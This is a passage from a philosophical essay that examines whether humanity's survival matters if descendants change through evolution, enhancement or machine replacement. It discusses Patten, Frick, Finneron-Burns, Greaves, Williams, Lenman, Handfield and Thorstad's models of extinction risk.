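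Scheffler thinks people legitimately preserve a tradition by extending it creatively, which they can do only if they are free to draw on many values, practices and ideas. Speakers keep a language alive by coining new words, for example. If they refused to add words for anything invented after 1800, their children would need another language to talk about telephones, and might soon use it for everything else. The Philosophical Salon's *How Not to Be Replaced* argues similarly that people who bind themselves too strongly to the past will see a more adaptable culture replace their own.

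If Scheffler is right, anyone who wants humanity's traditions to last should expect them to change, and should not take the change as evidence that they have died. This weakens the pessimist's argument that when customs change, what people care about ends. But Scheffler's argument covers only some kinds of change. Preserving a tradition creatively means extending it, and a generation that forgot its inheritance would have nothing to extend. Scheffler also has in mind people who adapt their own practices for their own reasons. When competition forces a change that almost nobody wanted, as in the evolutionary futures Assadi describes, it is much less clear that anyone is carrying a tradition forward.

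In *Rethinking Culture*, Patten (2011) tries to say exactly when a culture has changed and when it has disappeared. He argues that a culture's survival doesn't depend on its members keeping certain core beliefs, because members of any large group disagree about nearly everything, and a culture can survive a change in its core beliefs. His example is Quebec, which he takes from the philosopher Will Kymlicka. During the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, French-speaking Quebecers transformed their values and institutions, and the Catholic Church lost much of its influence. Most observers would still say that Quebec's culture survived.

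Patten also rejects the view that a culture survives if its own members choose the changes. The counterexample is the ecologist John Terborgh's story about Misael, a member of the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon. Misael was a legendary archer in his home village. He moved his family to the river port of Boca Manu because the school there was better, although his skill was nearly useless there and he had to take menial work. His children would grow up speaking Spanish, with teachers and later bosses who were not Machiguenga. If enough families do the same, Machiguenga culture will disappear, even though nobody forced them to leave.

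Terborgh thought the culture was being lost because the children would not learn archery or "think like a Machiguenga". His critics answered that the Machiguenga had always been changing, through contact with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries and rubber companies. Patten agrees that the culture was being lost, but for a different reason. On Patten's account, a culture continues as long as its existing members control how the next generation is socialised, through families, schools, workplaces, media and language. Quebecers brought up the generation that overturned their way of life, and that generation brought up the next. In Boca Manu, however, outsiders would mostly shape Misael's children.

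Patten notes that biologists who define species by lineage reason in much the same way, with reproduction in place of upbringing. But his account handles branching better than Hennig's rule. He argues that the cultures of France and French Canada in 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, although by then they were clearly two cultures. Since two different things can't both be identical to a third, continuing a culture must require less than being the same culture. Using this distinction, which Patten takes from Parfit, an optimist could say that people on two planets both continue humanity, without having to decide which of them, if either, *is* humanity.

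By Patten's test, a culture can continue through the slow change as long as each generation brings up the next. Biological descent is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass the test. Immigrants' children can carry on a culture that other people's ancestors founded, while governments that took indigenous children away to residential schools stopped a culture from being passed on, even though the family lines continued.

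### Fifty thousand small steps

Even if neither a species nor a culture has to stay the same to survive, gradual change might still end one. Someone could argue that it never would, because a slight difference can't turn a human generation into a non-human one. People alive today are human, and their children will differ from them only slightly. At twenty years per generation, a million years is 50,000 generations, and repeating the reasoning for each one leads to the conclusion that the last generation is human too, whatever it has become.

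This reasoning goes wrong somewhere, because it also works backwards. If a human's parents are always human, then the fish we descend from were human too. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

The mistake depends on what "human" means. If it means being sufficiently like present people, small differences can add up. Suppose average height rose by a fiftieth of a millimetre in each generation. Nobody would notice the change from parents to children, but after 50,000 generations people would be a metre taller. People could similarly stop being sufficiently like us even if there were no particular generation at which they stopped, just as a child becomes an adult without doing so on any particular day.

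If "human" means belonging to one unbroken lineage, the forward argument is sound as long as the lineage doesn't split, because every descendant of a member is also a member. (This doesn't make our fish ancestors human under Hennig's rule, because the lineage has split many times since they lived.) But if we knew only that the last generation was human in this sense, we would know its ancestry and very little else, since its members could still resemble oysters.

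An optimist who says that humanity survives because no single step ends it is therefore relying on the second meaning while hoping for the comfort of the first. A pessimist may be tempted to point at how different the last generation is and speak as though that difference were a death. But people could live full lives in every one of the 50,000 generations, so a large difference between the first and the last doesn't by itself mean that the slow change has victims. This doesn't settle whether anyone now should care about the whole series.

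### What ancestry leaves out

The pessimist can accept all of this and reply that sameness of lineage concerns only ancestry and doesn't show that anything worth having was kept. If, as Hull's view implies, reason and a moral sense aren't essential to *Homo sapiens*, the species could survive in beings that have neither. Crane discusses the possibility of creatures genetically indistinguishable from humans evolving independently on a distant planet. On Hull's view they wouldn't belong to our species, because a species can't evolve twice. But if they loved their children and wrote poems, most people would find more of what they value in humanity among them than among descendants of ours who did neither.

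Patten concedes much the same about cultures. Some people are attached to their culture because of particular characteristics, and he accepts that those characteristics may be lost even if the culture survives. In 1970, a devout Quebecer who had loved the old Catholic province might have taken little comfort in hearing that Quebec's culture had survived.

This is a good answer to an optimist who thinks that an unbroken lineage is enough. It doesn't establish the pessimist's conclusion, because a lineage may keep what people value even if it doesn't have to. Patten argues that upbringing makes this more likely. Because parents pass on much of what they love, usually on purpose, Misael has a better chance of finding the rituals he cares about among people raised by other Machiguenga than in Boca Manu, even though the definition of Machiguenga culture doesn't include those rituals.

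Some people also care about the lineage itself. Patten describes an attachment that grows out of shared history and upbringing and need not depend on admirable features. The pessimist may call this sentimental, but premise (2) is open to the same charge, because it makes everything depend on whether beings like us persist. If descent from present humans doesn't matter in itself, the pessimist should explain why resemblance to them matters so much. The natural explanation is that present humans have valuable features, but then the pessimist has to name those features and show that the slow change would destroy them.

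## What would have to survive for humanity to have survived?

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick lists features that he thinks make humanity special: the capacity for complex language and rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and science, and a sense of history. He argues that humanity has final value, which means that it is valuable for its own sake, and compares it to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Valuing such a thing properly includes caring that it lasts. Someone who didn't mind whether a coral reef died next year would not really love it. Frick concludes that the right response to humanity's value includes being ready to ensure its survival.

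This is different from wanting more happy people. If the aim were only to have as many happy lives as possible, it would be no worse for many trillions of people to live at once and then die out than for the same number to live one generation after another for millions of years. On Frick's account, the long history can be worth more, because someone can cherish a thing and want it to last without wanting more of it. He thinks we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, but accepts that this reason may give way if people's lives are not worth living.

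Near the end of the paper, Frick imagines a future in which each generation vanishes before the next is born. Nobody knows that anyone lived before them, so every generation has to start again from nothing. These people are biologically just like us, and their species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would have disappeared. If he is right, beings like present humans could persist without preserving much of what we care about. It is a separate question whether premise (2) is true, that what we care about could not persist without such beings. Frick explicitly leaves open whether a transition to posthumans would be a loss.

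Frick's list suggests that what survives need not be human, since posthumans might have every capacity on it. His comparison with works of art suggests the opposite, because people who love a painting usually want that painting and not an improved version. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks that anyone who wants to prevent extinction in order to conserve something valuable that already exists will naturally define humanity by its mental and physical similarity to people alive now. Radically alien descendants would then not count as part of humanity.

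This is probably the most sympathetic basis for premise (2). It explains why resemblance to present humans could matter without assuming that present humans are better than whatever comes after them. But it is an odd basis for indifference to extinction, because the regular who dreads the pub's conversion would still call the fire brigade if the pub caught fire tonight.

### Could good lives be enough?

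Some philosophers doubt that humanity has any value beyond the lives of the people in it. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that views like Frick's, which accept such value, face a problem when it conflicts with people's welfare. In his examples, extinction means only that births stop, so nobody dies early. He thinks extinction would be better if all future lives would be slightly worse than no life at all, but survival would be better if they would all be just barely worth living. He then imagines changing the lives from bad to good one at a time and asks at what point survival becomes the better outcome.

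On Fanciullo's view, humanity's survival is better than extinction when the good in people's lives outweighs the bad. If survival also has value of its own, it can be better even when the bad outweighs the good. Suppose a million future people each have a welfare of either +1 or −1, and humanity's survival is worth another 100. With 499,951 good lives and 500,049 bad ones, total welfare is −98, but the extra 100 brings the total to +2, so survival counts as better than extinction. Fanciullo finds this implausible, and thinks that Frick and others could avoid it only by placing arbitrary limits on when the extra value counts.

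The objection has some force against anyone who thinks humanity's own value is enormous, because that value could justify a great deal of misery. It is weaker against a modest version of Frick's view. When the good and bad in people's lives are almost equal, it doesn't seem absurd for the survival of art, science and moral thought to tip the balance. In any case, Fanciullo's argument doesn't help the pessimist, because if welfare is all that counts, a good posthuman life counts for as much as an equally good human one, and premise (2) is false.

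### Humans without humanity

The simplest definition of humanity is all the humans there are, so humanity would end when the last human died. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns describes three futures in which humans would still exist but many people might think that humanity had ended.

In one scenario, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman alive, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. Finneron-Burns doubts that people who work to prevent extinction would be reassured to hear that a few happy people had survived. In another, a global virus destroys people's ability to reason. They are still biologically *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. In the last, everybody leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate disaster or a totalitarian world government.

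The virus is the most useful of these cases because it need not kill anyone or make anyone unhappy. If we think it would end humanity, that must be because people would lose their ability to reason and everything that depends on it. Parfit described people who think extinction would be terrible mainly because the greatest achievements in science, the arts and social justice are still to come. Finneron-Burns points out that these people should not prefer the virus to extinction, because either would prevent those achievements.

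The case of the surviving couple is harder to interpret because people may be reacting to the billions of deaths. The case of universal misery is harder still. It seems natural to say that humanity has survived but that its survival has become a misfortune, as a prisoner can survive in terrible conditions. Finneron-Burns recognises that flourishing may be part of what humanity *is*, or part of what makes humanity valuable. On either view, the existence of human bodies alone gives us little reason to prolong a future of unrelieved misery.

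The pessimist can respond by amending premise (2) to require that beings like present humans persist and that they reason, share a culture and flourish. The amended premise is more believable but less closely connected to premise (1). Bodies and customs will probably change a great deal, but there is far less evidence that people's descendants will stop reasoning or be miserable.

Finneron-Burns agrees with Frick that we can cherish something without wanting more instances of it, but she doubts that he can apply this to humanity. She argues that there can't be several humanities, because even people on different planets would all belong to the same one. Frick must therefore be talking about individual humans. But humans die, and if cherishing them doesn't commit us to creating any more, we could cherish them while letting humanity go extinct. Frick told her that he doesn't intend this conclusion.

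She suggests that humanity is more like a forest than like the Great Sphinx of Giza. People can preserve the Sphinx without building anything new, but someone who wants a forest to last has to replace its trees as they die, though they don't have to plant a second forest. This seems to give Frick the conclusion he needs, that we can have reason to ensure there are always enough people for humanity to continue without having reason to make the population as large as possible. It remains vague how many people are enough, just as it is vague how many trees make a forest.

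The comparison also helps us think about slow change, although Finneron-Burns doesn't use it that way. Over several centuries, birches in a wood may give way to oaks. Some people who love the wood will miss the birches, but few would say the wood might as well have burned down. They would probably feel differently if somebody replaced all the trees with plastic ones.

### Humanity without humans

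Humanity could perhaps survive without any humans, if what makes it valuable is reason, culture and flourishing. Bostrom accepted this in 2013, when he defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. He saw no reason to think the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". People might evolve or alter themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans. He thought this need not be a catastrophe, and might even be very desirable, depending on what they became.

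Ord's definition is similar, but he puts more weight on morality. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him explaining that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. They can examine the world and try to do what is best, and if they fail, there may be no one else who can. If humans gave rise to new kinds of moral agents, Ord would count those as humanity too. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay on transhumanism, quotes him saying he loves humanity for its "capacity to flourish", not because it is *Homo sapiens*.

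Bostrom and Ord therefore both reject premise (2). But intelligence alone seems too weak a requirement, since a civilisation of intelligent machines that felt nothing could count as humanity on Bostrom's definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) avoids this problem by adding sentience, which for Greaves involves a capacity for well-being. She thinks that if extinction is to count as an existential catastrophe, it is best defined as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

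Greaves would not be concerned merely because *Homo sapiens* had evolved into another species. She thinks that, from an impartial point of view, enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligence or even a competing species could replace humans without an existential catastrophe, provided the successors were intelligent and sentient. In a footnote, she adds that even AI that felt nothing could take over without catastrophe if it went on to create many other beings with good lives.

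One might ask why these capacities must originate on Earth if they are all that matters. Greaves answers that an alien civilisation would not reduce the loss of life from Earth. The aliens would presumably have existed anyway, so their good lives would not replace any that humanity's end had prevented.

A species that evolved on Earth after humans died out is a harder case. Its members would be intelligent life from Earth, so they would seem to satisfy Bostrom's definition. Yet Convergence Analysis quotes an earlier paper in which Bostrom said that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. The organization prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants". That is sensible for anyone trying to work out what depends on our survival, but it doesn't show that descent from humans makes a life more valuable. If intelligent raccoons wrote symphonies fifty million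 years from now, Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would have no obvious reason to value their music less than that of our descendants.

Finneron-Burns agrees that humanity could continue without humans if it consisted only of capacities, achievements and flourishing. For example, people might upload their minds to machines, keeping their memories and values. The uploads might live longer than we do, feel no physical pain and have more time for leisure. But she argues that if it makes no difference who has the capacities, perhaps we should stop trying to delay human extinction and work on whatever would best carry those capacities forward. Derek Shiller defends a similar conclusion.

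Finneron-Burns disagrees. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her view, humanity would end if uploads or AI systems replaced humans, even if the replacements could do everything humans can. She thinks it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

That is a very strong claim, because it treats a flourishing society of uploaded people, who remember their childhoods and still write songs, the same as an empty planet. Mogensen considers a future with billions of minds on computers, all derived from scans of human brains made long before, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. He expects many people to see this as very different in value from what we usually imagine as extinction.

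The three cases don't support Finneron-Burns's stronger claim. In each of them people keep their bodies and lose something else, which is evidence that bodies are not enough, but not that they are necessary. Even if uploads don't belong to humanity, their lives could be worth a great deal, because a definition of humanity settles only whether humanity has ended, not the value of whatever comes next.

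It is also unclear how the definition applies to slow evolution. Finneron-Burns uses "humans" to mean members of *Homo sapiens*, so humanity would apparently end if our descendants became another species of *Homo*, even if they reasoned and flourished as well as we do. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not regard this as the extinction of humanity or as particularly bad.

### What matters to us

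Finneron-Burns takes one possible reason for including human bodies in what must survive from the philosopher Bernard Williams. We feel kinship with our own kind, so it may matter to us whether humans or robots have our capacities, even though it would make no difference from the point of view of the universe.

Williams develops this idea in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. People once assumed that human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things, usually a high one. Williams thinks Bertrand Russell kept part of this assumption when he dwelt on the brevity of human life and the smallness of the Earth. Russell still seemed to be measuring humans on a cosmic scale, but ranked them very low. Williams denies that such a scale exists. If the universe has no point of view, human activities can't be insignificant to it, and they can have or lack significance only from our own point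 of view.

To us, the fact that someone is human is often reason enough to act. If we hear that people are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent they are. Critics such as Peter Singer call this preference for humans speciesism and compare it to racism. Singer thinks killing humans is more serious than killing other animals because of features such as self-awareness, rationality and a moral sense.

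*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Singer and other critics, including Julian Savulescu. Grau says Williams would ask why features such as reason matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value that. If they are simply better than other features, it is hard to explain what "better" means without returning to the idea of cosmic importance. Grau thinks someone can value reason but not humanity without making a mistake, but that person's values have no firmer foundation than anyone else's.

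If Williams is right, the pessimist may be able to defend premise (2) without naming the valuable features of present humans and showing that slow change would destroy them. The pessimist can say that humans matter to us because they are human, and that descendants who are no longer human will not matter in the same way. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves can't dismiss this as prejudice unless they can explain why intelligence, moral agency or sentience is a better ultimate reason for valuing someone.

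There may be an answer in the case of sentience. A being that can suffer has something at stake in how others treat it, whether or not anyone else cares. Williams would probably reply that our concern for suffering is a human concern. That may be true, but most of us have that concern, and it already extends beyond our species.

Williams's argument supports much less than premise (2). He says that human beings are *more* important to us than other creatures, which allows other creatures to be important too. According to Grau, Williams regards sympathy for other animals as a human disposition that we have reason to extend. Grau adds that membership of the human species can count morally without always being decisive, and that a non-human might sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. The pessimist's argument works only if resemblance to present humans is very nearly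 the only thing that counts. And if importance depends on what matters to us, the many people who care about strange descendants are as entitled to their attachment as the pessimist is to indifference.

Williams also imagines aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Someone who relied entirely on Singer's criteria might have trouble explaining why we should resist them. Williams thinks we could resist out of loyalty to our species, as a people might defend its culture against a group that wanted to dominate or assimilate it. He knows that such loyalties have often gone together with lies and violence, but he doesn't think our sense of identity as a species is shameful.

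Loyalty of this kind is a good reason to oppose machines that would replace us against our will. It is much less relevant to gradual change, in which no outsider arrives and people go on raising their own children. A people can fight off a conqueror without insisting that its great-grandchildren live exactly as it does. Loyalty to the human species also couldn't easily justify indifference to the risk that every human will die this century.

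### What each answer implies

Frick's vanishing generations have the species, its capacities and embodied human life, but they lack a shared culture and a memory of the past, which people might also hope to preserve. Jonathan Knutzen argues that early extinction would be bad because it would prevent some further cultural developments that would make human history as a whole more meaningful. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) argues that if a collective history is meaningful in the way an individual life is, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen describes.

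Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard offer another argument that appeals to the past. As Fanciullo explains, they think letting humanity die out would wrong people who made great sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living. These arguments depend more on our descendants' connection to the past than on their anatomy. Posthumans could carry on what their ancestors had begun as long as they knew about it, and even people with bodies exactly like ours would need that knowledge.

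Others may care most about the values that will govern the future. Mogensen says our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways, but may still be the best available starting point for a morally good future. On this view, it doesn't matter how alien our descendants' bodies and minds become, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". The test is whether each change in values could be ratified. The abolition of slavery would presumably pass, but a change that spread only because it helped some groups outcompete others might not.

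The table applies each answer to three kinds of change.

| What has to survive | Slow evolution | Deliberate enhancement | Machine replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species *Homo sapiens* | Humanity survives under Hennig's rule if the lineage never splits, but probably ends under Kornet and McAllister's | It survives small edits; larger ones raise the same dispute about where a species ends | It ends |
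| Capacities | It survives if descendants keep the capacities | It survives, and its capacities may grow | It survives if the machines have intelligence (Bostrom), moral agency (Ord), or both intelligence and sentience (Greaves) |
| Culture and memory | It survives if each generation teaches the next | It survives if enhanced people carry on what they inherit | It survives if the machines carry on human traditions, and not merely store records of them |
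| Values | It survives if the changes in values could be ratified, but blind drift may end it | It survives on the same condition, however strange people's bodies become | It survives if the machines' values developed from ours by acceptable steps |
| Embodied human life, with reason, culture and flourishing | Unclear once descendants no longer belong to *Homo sapiens* | It survives while people's bodies remain human | It ends, however well the machines live (Finneron-Burns) |

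The last column supports the pessimist most clearly, since two of the answers there imply that replacement by machines would end humanity. But the pessimist's argument is meant to apply even if nobody builds such machines. For slow evolution, only the first and last rows offer the pessimist much support, and neither is conclusive.

A catastrophe this century is much easier to judge than slow change. Mogensen notes that the sooner extinction happens, the less it matters how we define humanity, because there will be fewer hard cases. If everyone died soon and left no successors, there would be no species, no human bodies, and nobody to reason, remember or hold values. Someone who can't decide between the five answers can therefore be sure that near-term extinction would destroy what matters, even if they are quite unsure whether slow change would.

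## If the end is certain, does it matter when it comes?

The pessimist can admit that a catastrophe this century would destroy everything worth saving in humanity and still see little point in preventing it, because of premise (3), that delaying a certain loss is worth little. If beings like present humans will disappear anyway, a catastrophe only makes them disappear sooner.

The past makes it hard to believe that the timing of humanity's end doesn't matter if the end is certain. Fanciullo points out that if humanity had ended in 1900, the world would have lost all the good in the lives of everyone who has existed since. The end was as certain then as it is now. Preventing a catastrophe in 1900 would only have delayed humanity's end, but everyone now alive was born during that delay.

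### A view from outside time

Lenman (2002) gives the most careful support for the premise in *On becoming extinct*, arguing that from an abstract, impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humanity dies out. This point of view requires us to look at history as a whole and ignore which part of it we live in. Whether humanity ends in 2100 or a million years later, there will be a last generation whose projects nobody will carry on. That is a misfortune for those people, but it happens once in either case, and delaying extinction doesn't prevent it.

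If the longer history is better, it must be better in some other way. In a passage that Handfield quotes, Lenman rejects the suggestion that an early end would cut humanity off in its youth. The present will seem like humanity's childhood if humans go on for countless millennia, but an alien observer will see it as their old age if they disappear tomorrow. A child who dies at six misses stages that a human life normally has. A species has no normal stages to miss unless history is heading towards some goal, and Lenman assumes that very few people today believe it is.

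Lenman also questions whether it is good in itself for a valuable thing to last. His examples are white rhinoceroses and jazz. We can be glad that the world contains both without thinking it would be better if they filled as much of history as possible. Jazz lovers don't regret that nobody played jazz in the Middle Ages. Handfield similarly argues that anyone who thinks the world should contain the richest possible variety of species for as long as possible ought to want the dinosaurs back, which he finds absurd.

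Handfield also imagines two complete histories of a species. In one, a population about the size of New York's lasts for a short time. In the other, a population about the size of Swindon's, a town in England, lasts for much longer. The same total number of people live in each, and every life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He finds it plausible that a longer life is better for a single person, so Haydn's life might be better than Mozart's even if they achieved the same amount. But he doubts that the same is true of a species.

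These examples are good evidence that duration has no value of its own. They are much weaker evidence for premise (3), because both of Handfield's histories contain the same lives. A nuclear war would prevent the lives of the next million years, not squeeze them into this century, so delaying the end may still be very valuable because of what happens during the delay.

### Caring about what already exists

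Frick, who holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, thinks Lenman's examples misdescribe what it is to value something. Valuing a thing means caring about its survival from now on, which is different from wanting it spread over as much time as possible. A woman who loves jazz doesn't wish that monks had played it, but she will be dismayed if the last clubs close and nobody young learns the music. A ranger who protects white rhinos from poachers wants them to go on existing, and isn't trying to increase the share of the Earth's history that includes rhinos.

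Handfield discusses a similar attitude defended by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have some reason to keep the particular valuable things we already have, even if we could replace them with something as good or better. As Handfield explains, this reason doesn't depend on how old a thing is or how long it will last. So a restorer who knows that a fresco will crumble within five centuries still has reason to save it from a flood tonight.

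Handfield argues that reasons to conserve objects are very weak when nobody is left to enjoy them. In his example, a meteorite kills everyone, but the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for some years longer if one person first suffered something like a hard kick in the shins. He finds it extremely difficult to believe that the extra years for the paintings would justify the kick. That seems right, but humanity's survival is different, because it would leave people to enjoy the paintings and everything else. His claim that reasons to conserve can be outweighed is more convincing, and both Cohen and Frick accept it.

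Frick's reply doesn't show that a longer history is better from Lenman's impersonal point of view. Lenman thinks it reasonable for people to want successors, so he might agree that they have good reasons to keep humanity going, and say that these reasons come from their own place in time. But everyone who must decide whether to prevent extinction has a place in time. A government deciding whether to pay for vaccine research is choosing what will happen from now on. If Frick is right, it can have reason to protect humanity without first showing that longer histories are impersonally better.

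The reply is especially awkward for a pessimist who loves humanity as it is and for that reason accepts premise (2), that only the persistence of beings like present humans makes prevention worthwhile. On Frick's account, anyone who values present humanity in that way has reason to protect it now, even if it will eventually change into something else. So love of present humanity, which is the best motive for believing (2), is also a motive for rejecting (3).

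### Every patient dies

People value medical cures even though every cured patient will eventually die of something else. If an antibiotic saves a child from pneumonia and the child lives to eighty, the purpose of the treatment was to give the child those extra decades.

The explanation is that death is bad for people when it takes away good years they would otherwise have had. Handfield makes this point against Epicurus, and Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, calls it the deprivation account. Dying later anyway limits how much a cure can give people but doesn't make it worthless. If humanity is like a patient, premise (3) is true when the time gained by delaying extinction would be short or miserable, and false when it would be long and good.

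The comparison also allows for cases in which delay would be a mistake. Doctors sometimes stop treating a patient for whom more time would mean only more pain. Handfield thinks humanity will face something similar if it lasts long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, which will have become too hot to live on millions of years earlier. People who had moved to other solar systems would eventually meet the same fate. He argues that if every later life was sure to be wretched, it would be better on impartial grounds for humanity to end sooner, even though the people then alive might badly want successors. But that is not a reason to let humanity die out now, just as doctors don't withhold treatment from a child because they expect her to suffer in old age.

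The comparison with medicine fails because a cured patient enjoys the extra years, whereas humanity has no welfare of its own. The people who would live in the next million years don't exist yet, and if extinction comes first they never will, so it is hard to see how it could deprive them of anything. Living people would die too, but Mogensen notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems to differ in that nobody outlives them, and the comparison doesn't explain why that should matter.

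The generation that would otherwise be last gains from a delay, and Handfield adds that nobody loses by it. Some later generation will be last instead, but the delay hasn't made its members worse off, because without it they would never have existed. So in every possible history, a later end would have been better for somebody and worse for nobody. This is a real reason for delay, but Handfield warns that reasons of this type leave out how badly the new generations might live. They also leave out how well those generations might live, so if a delay of a million years brought billions of good lives into existence, those lives would count only through what they did for the generation before.

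Cholbi suggests that we can think of time as a kind of uniform space in which no part matters more than any other. Empty time has no value, but people need time to exist, so more time may allow more that is worth having. Someone who thinks this way can hope that humanity survives simply because the world would be better if it did, provided that future lives are good on balance. They needn't care whether later people share their values or remember them. Cholbi directs this argument mainly at Scheffler, who connects our concern for later generations with our wish to see what we value preserved. Cholbi adds that it also counts against Lenman's claim that extinction is bad only from the perspective of a particular generation.

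Lenman therefore has to deny that additional good lives make the world better. Many others deny this too. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton reports a common objection to adding up future happiness, that we have reason "to make people happy, not to make happy people". Most of us don't think a couple who decide not to have a happy child have made the world worse.

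But if additional good lives never make the world better, it would have been no worse, impersonally, if the last humans had died peacefully in the Stone Age. There would have been no medicine and no music beyond bone flutes, but nobody would have been alive to miss them. Some philosophers will accept this surprising result. Others will see it as a good reason to think that new lives count for something, even if parents have no duty to create them.

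### Dying with the work unfinished

Someone who gives no weight to additional happy lives might still think it worse for humanity to end early if that would leave important work undone. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) develops this idea from a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett didn't believe that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, but he thought it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete.

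Knutzen points out that many of these endeavours are recent. People have farmed for about 12,000 years, and relativity and quantum mechanics are only about a century old. Our ancestors took around a million years to get from one kind of stone tool to the next. We now build on the discoveries of earlier generations, and Knutzen sees no sign that we are running out of things to find.

This partly answers Lenman's point about childhood and old age. For Knutzen, it is enough that people have begun some worthwhile projects that take many generations, such as trying to understand nature. An astronomer can say that the search for life on other planets has only just started without knowing how long the species will last. Humanity can therefore die too soon for its projects, even if a species has no normal lifespan. Knutzen holds this view without believing that providence has set a goal for history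 or that progress is guaranteed.

Only some kinds of work give humanity a reason to continue existing. According to Knutzen, feeding everyone may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but it isn't a reason for there to be more people, since nobody would go hungry if nobody existed. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be one.

Handfield is more sceptical about progress. He doesn't think it matters how long progress continues, since discovering the same number of chemical elements more slowly would be no improvement. He finds it more plausible, though still doubtful, that the highest level we reach matters. If it does, a longer future would be useful until humanity reached its peak, but might do harm after that. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who says many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last fights,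 because they were so much worse than those of his prime.

Handfield expects the physical universe to eventually limit achievement in every field, so an argument from unfinished work can't justify delaying extinction forever. But humanity may not reach that limit for millions of years, so it doesn't give the pessimist a reason to be indifferent to extinction in the next few centuries.

### What one more century is worth

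Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model to calculate how much a delay is worth. In this model, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. The model suits premise (3) very well because it assumes a constant risk, which makes humanity's eventual end certain, however small the risk is.

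The level of risk makes no difference. Suppose a policy removes all of this century's risk, so that *f* = 1. Humanity is then sure to survive the century, and ends it with exactly the prospects it has today. The policy delays the whole uncertain future by one century, so it is worth one century. If the risk is high, there is more to remove, but humanity probably won't survive long afterwards, and the two effects balance exactly.

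So in a model where extinction is certain, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human existence, or roughly ten years of life for each of the about eight billion people alive. This is much less than the astronomical value that some advocates of prevention have in mind, and Thorstad points out that a policy that cut the risk by only a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty. But cutting the risk by a tenth would still do a lot of good.

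Thorstad's "existential risk pessimism" concerns how likely humanity is to survive, while the pessimist's thesis here concerns what survival would be worth. Someone could think that transformation makes the long future worthless even if they put existential risk at one in a million, or welcome a posthuman future even if they put the risk at one in two.

The result depends on every century being worth the same. Later centuries might be worth more because more people live in them, or because people live better and longer lives. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth a hundred times as much. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

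| Extinction risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* |

Growth makes prevention far more valuable, but only if the risk is low enough for humanity to reach the better centuries. Lasting safety has a similar effect. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century after that. In Thorstad's formula for this case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth about two-fifths of a century.

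*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a related effect, in which the risk of extinction makes people less willing to wait for future benefits. If births replace deaths, a family that cares equally about all its generations can expect someone to be there to benefit even though individuals die, but extinction would leave no one. If the family stays the same size and the risk of extinction is *M* per year, a benefit *t* years away is worth (1 − *M*)^*t* of what it would be worth today. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit fifty years away keeps about 95 per cent of its value, and at 1 per cent it keeps about 61 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it.

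Premise (3) is partly right, because delaying extinction is worth less if another disaster will probably follow soon. But premise (1) describes a different kind of loss. If the present human type disappears through slow evolution, the change will probably take hundreds of thousands of years, and it won't make the centuries before it any less valuable.

### If the descendants count for less

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about the value of those later centuries, and invented figures can show how much depends on it. Suppose that if humanity survives this century, people like us will last for another 100 centuries, each worth 1, and their altered descendants will then last for 10,000 more, each worth *w*. The future after this century is then worth 100 + 10,000*w*. A policy that cuts this century's extinction risk by one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9, makes that future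 one percentage point more likely, so the policy is worth a hundredth of that, or 1 + 100*w*.

| Value of a descendants' century (*w*) | Value of the whole future | Value of a one-point cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as a present human century) | 10,100 | 101 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 6 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −400 | −4 |

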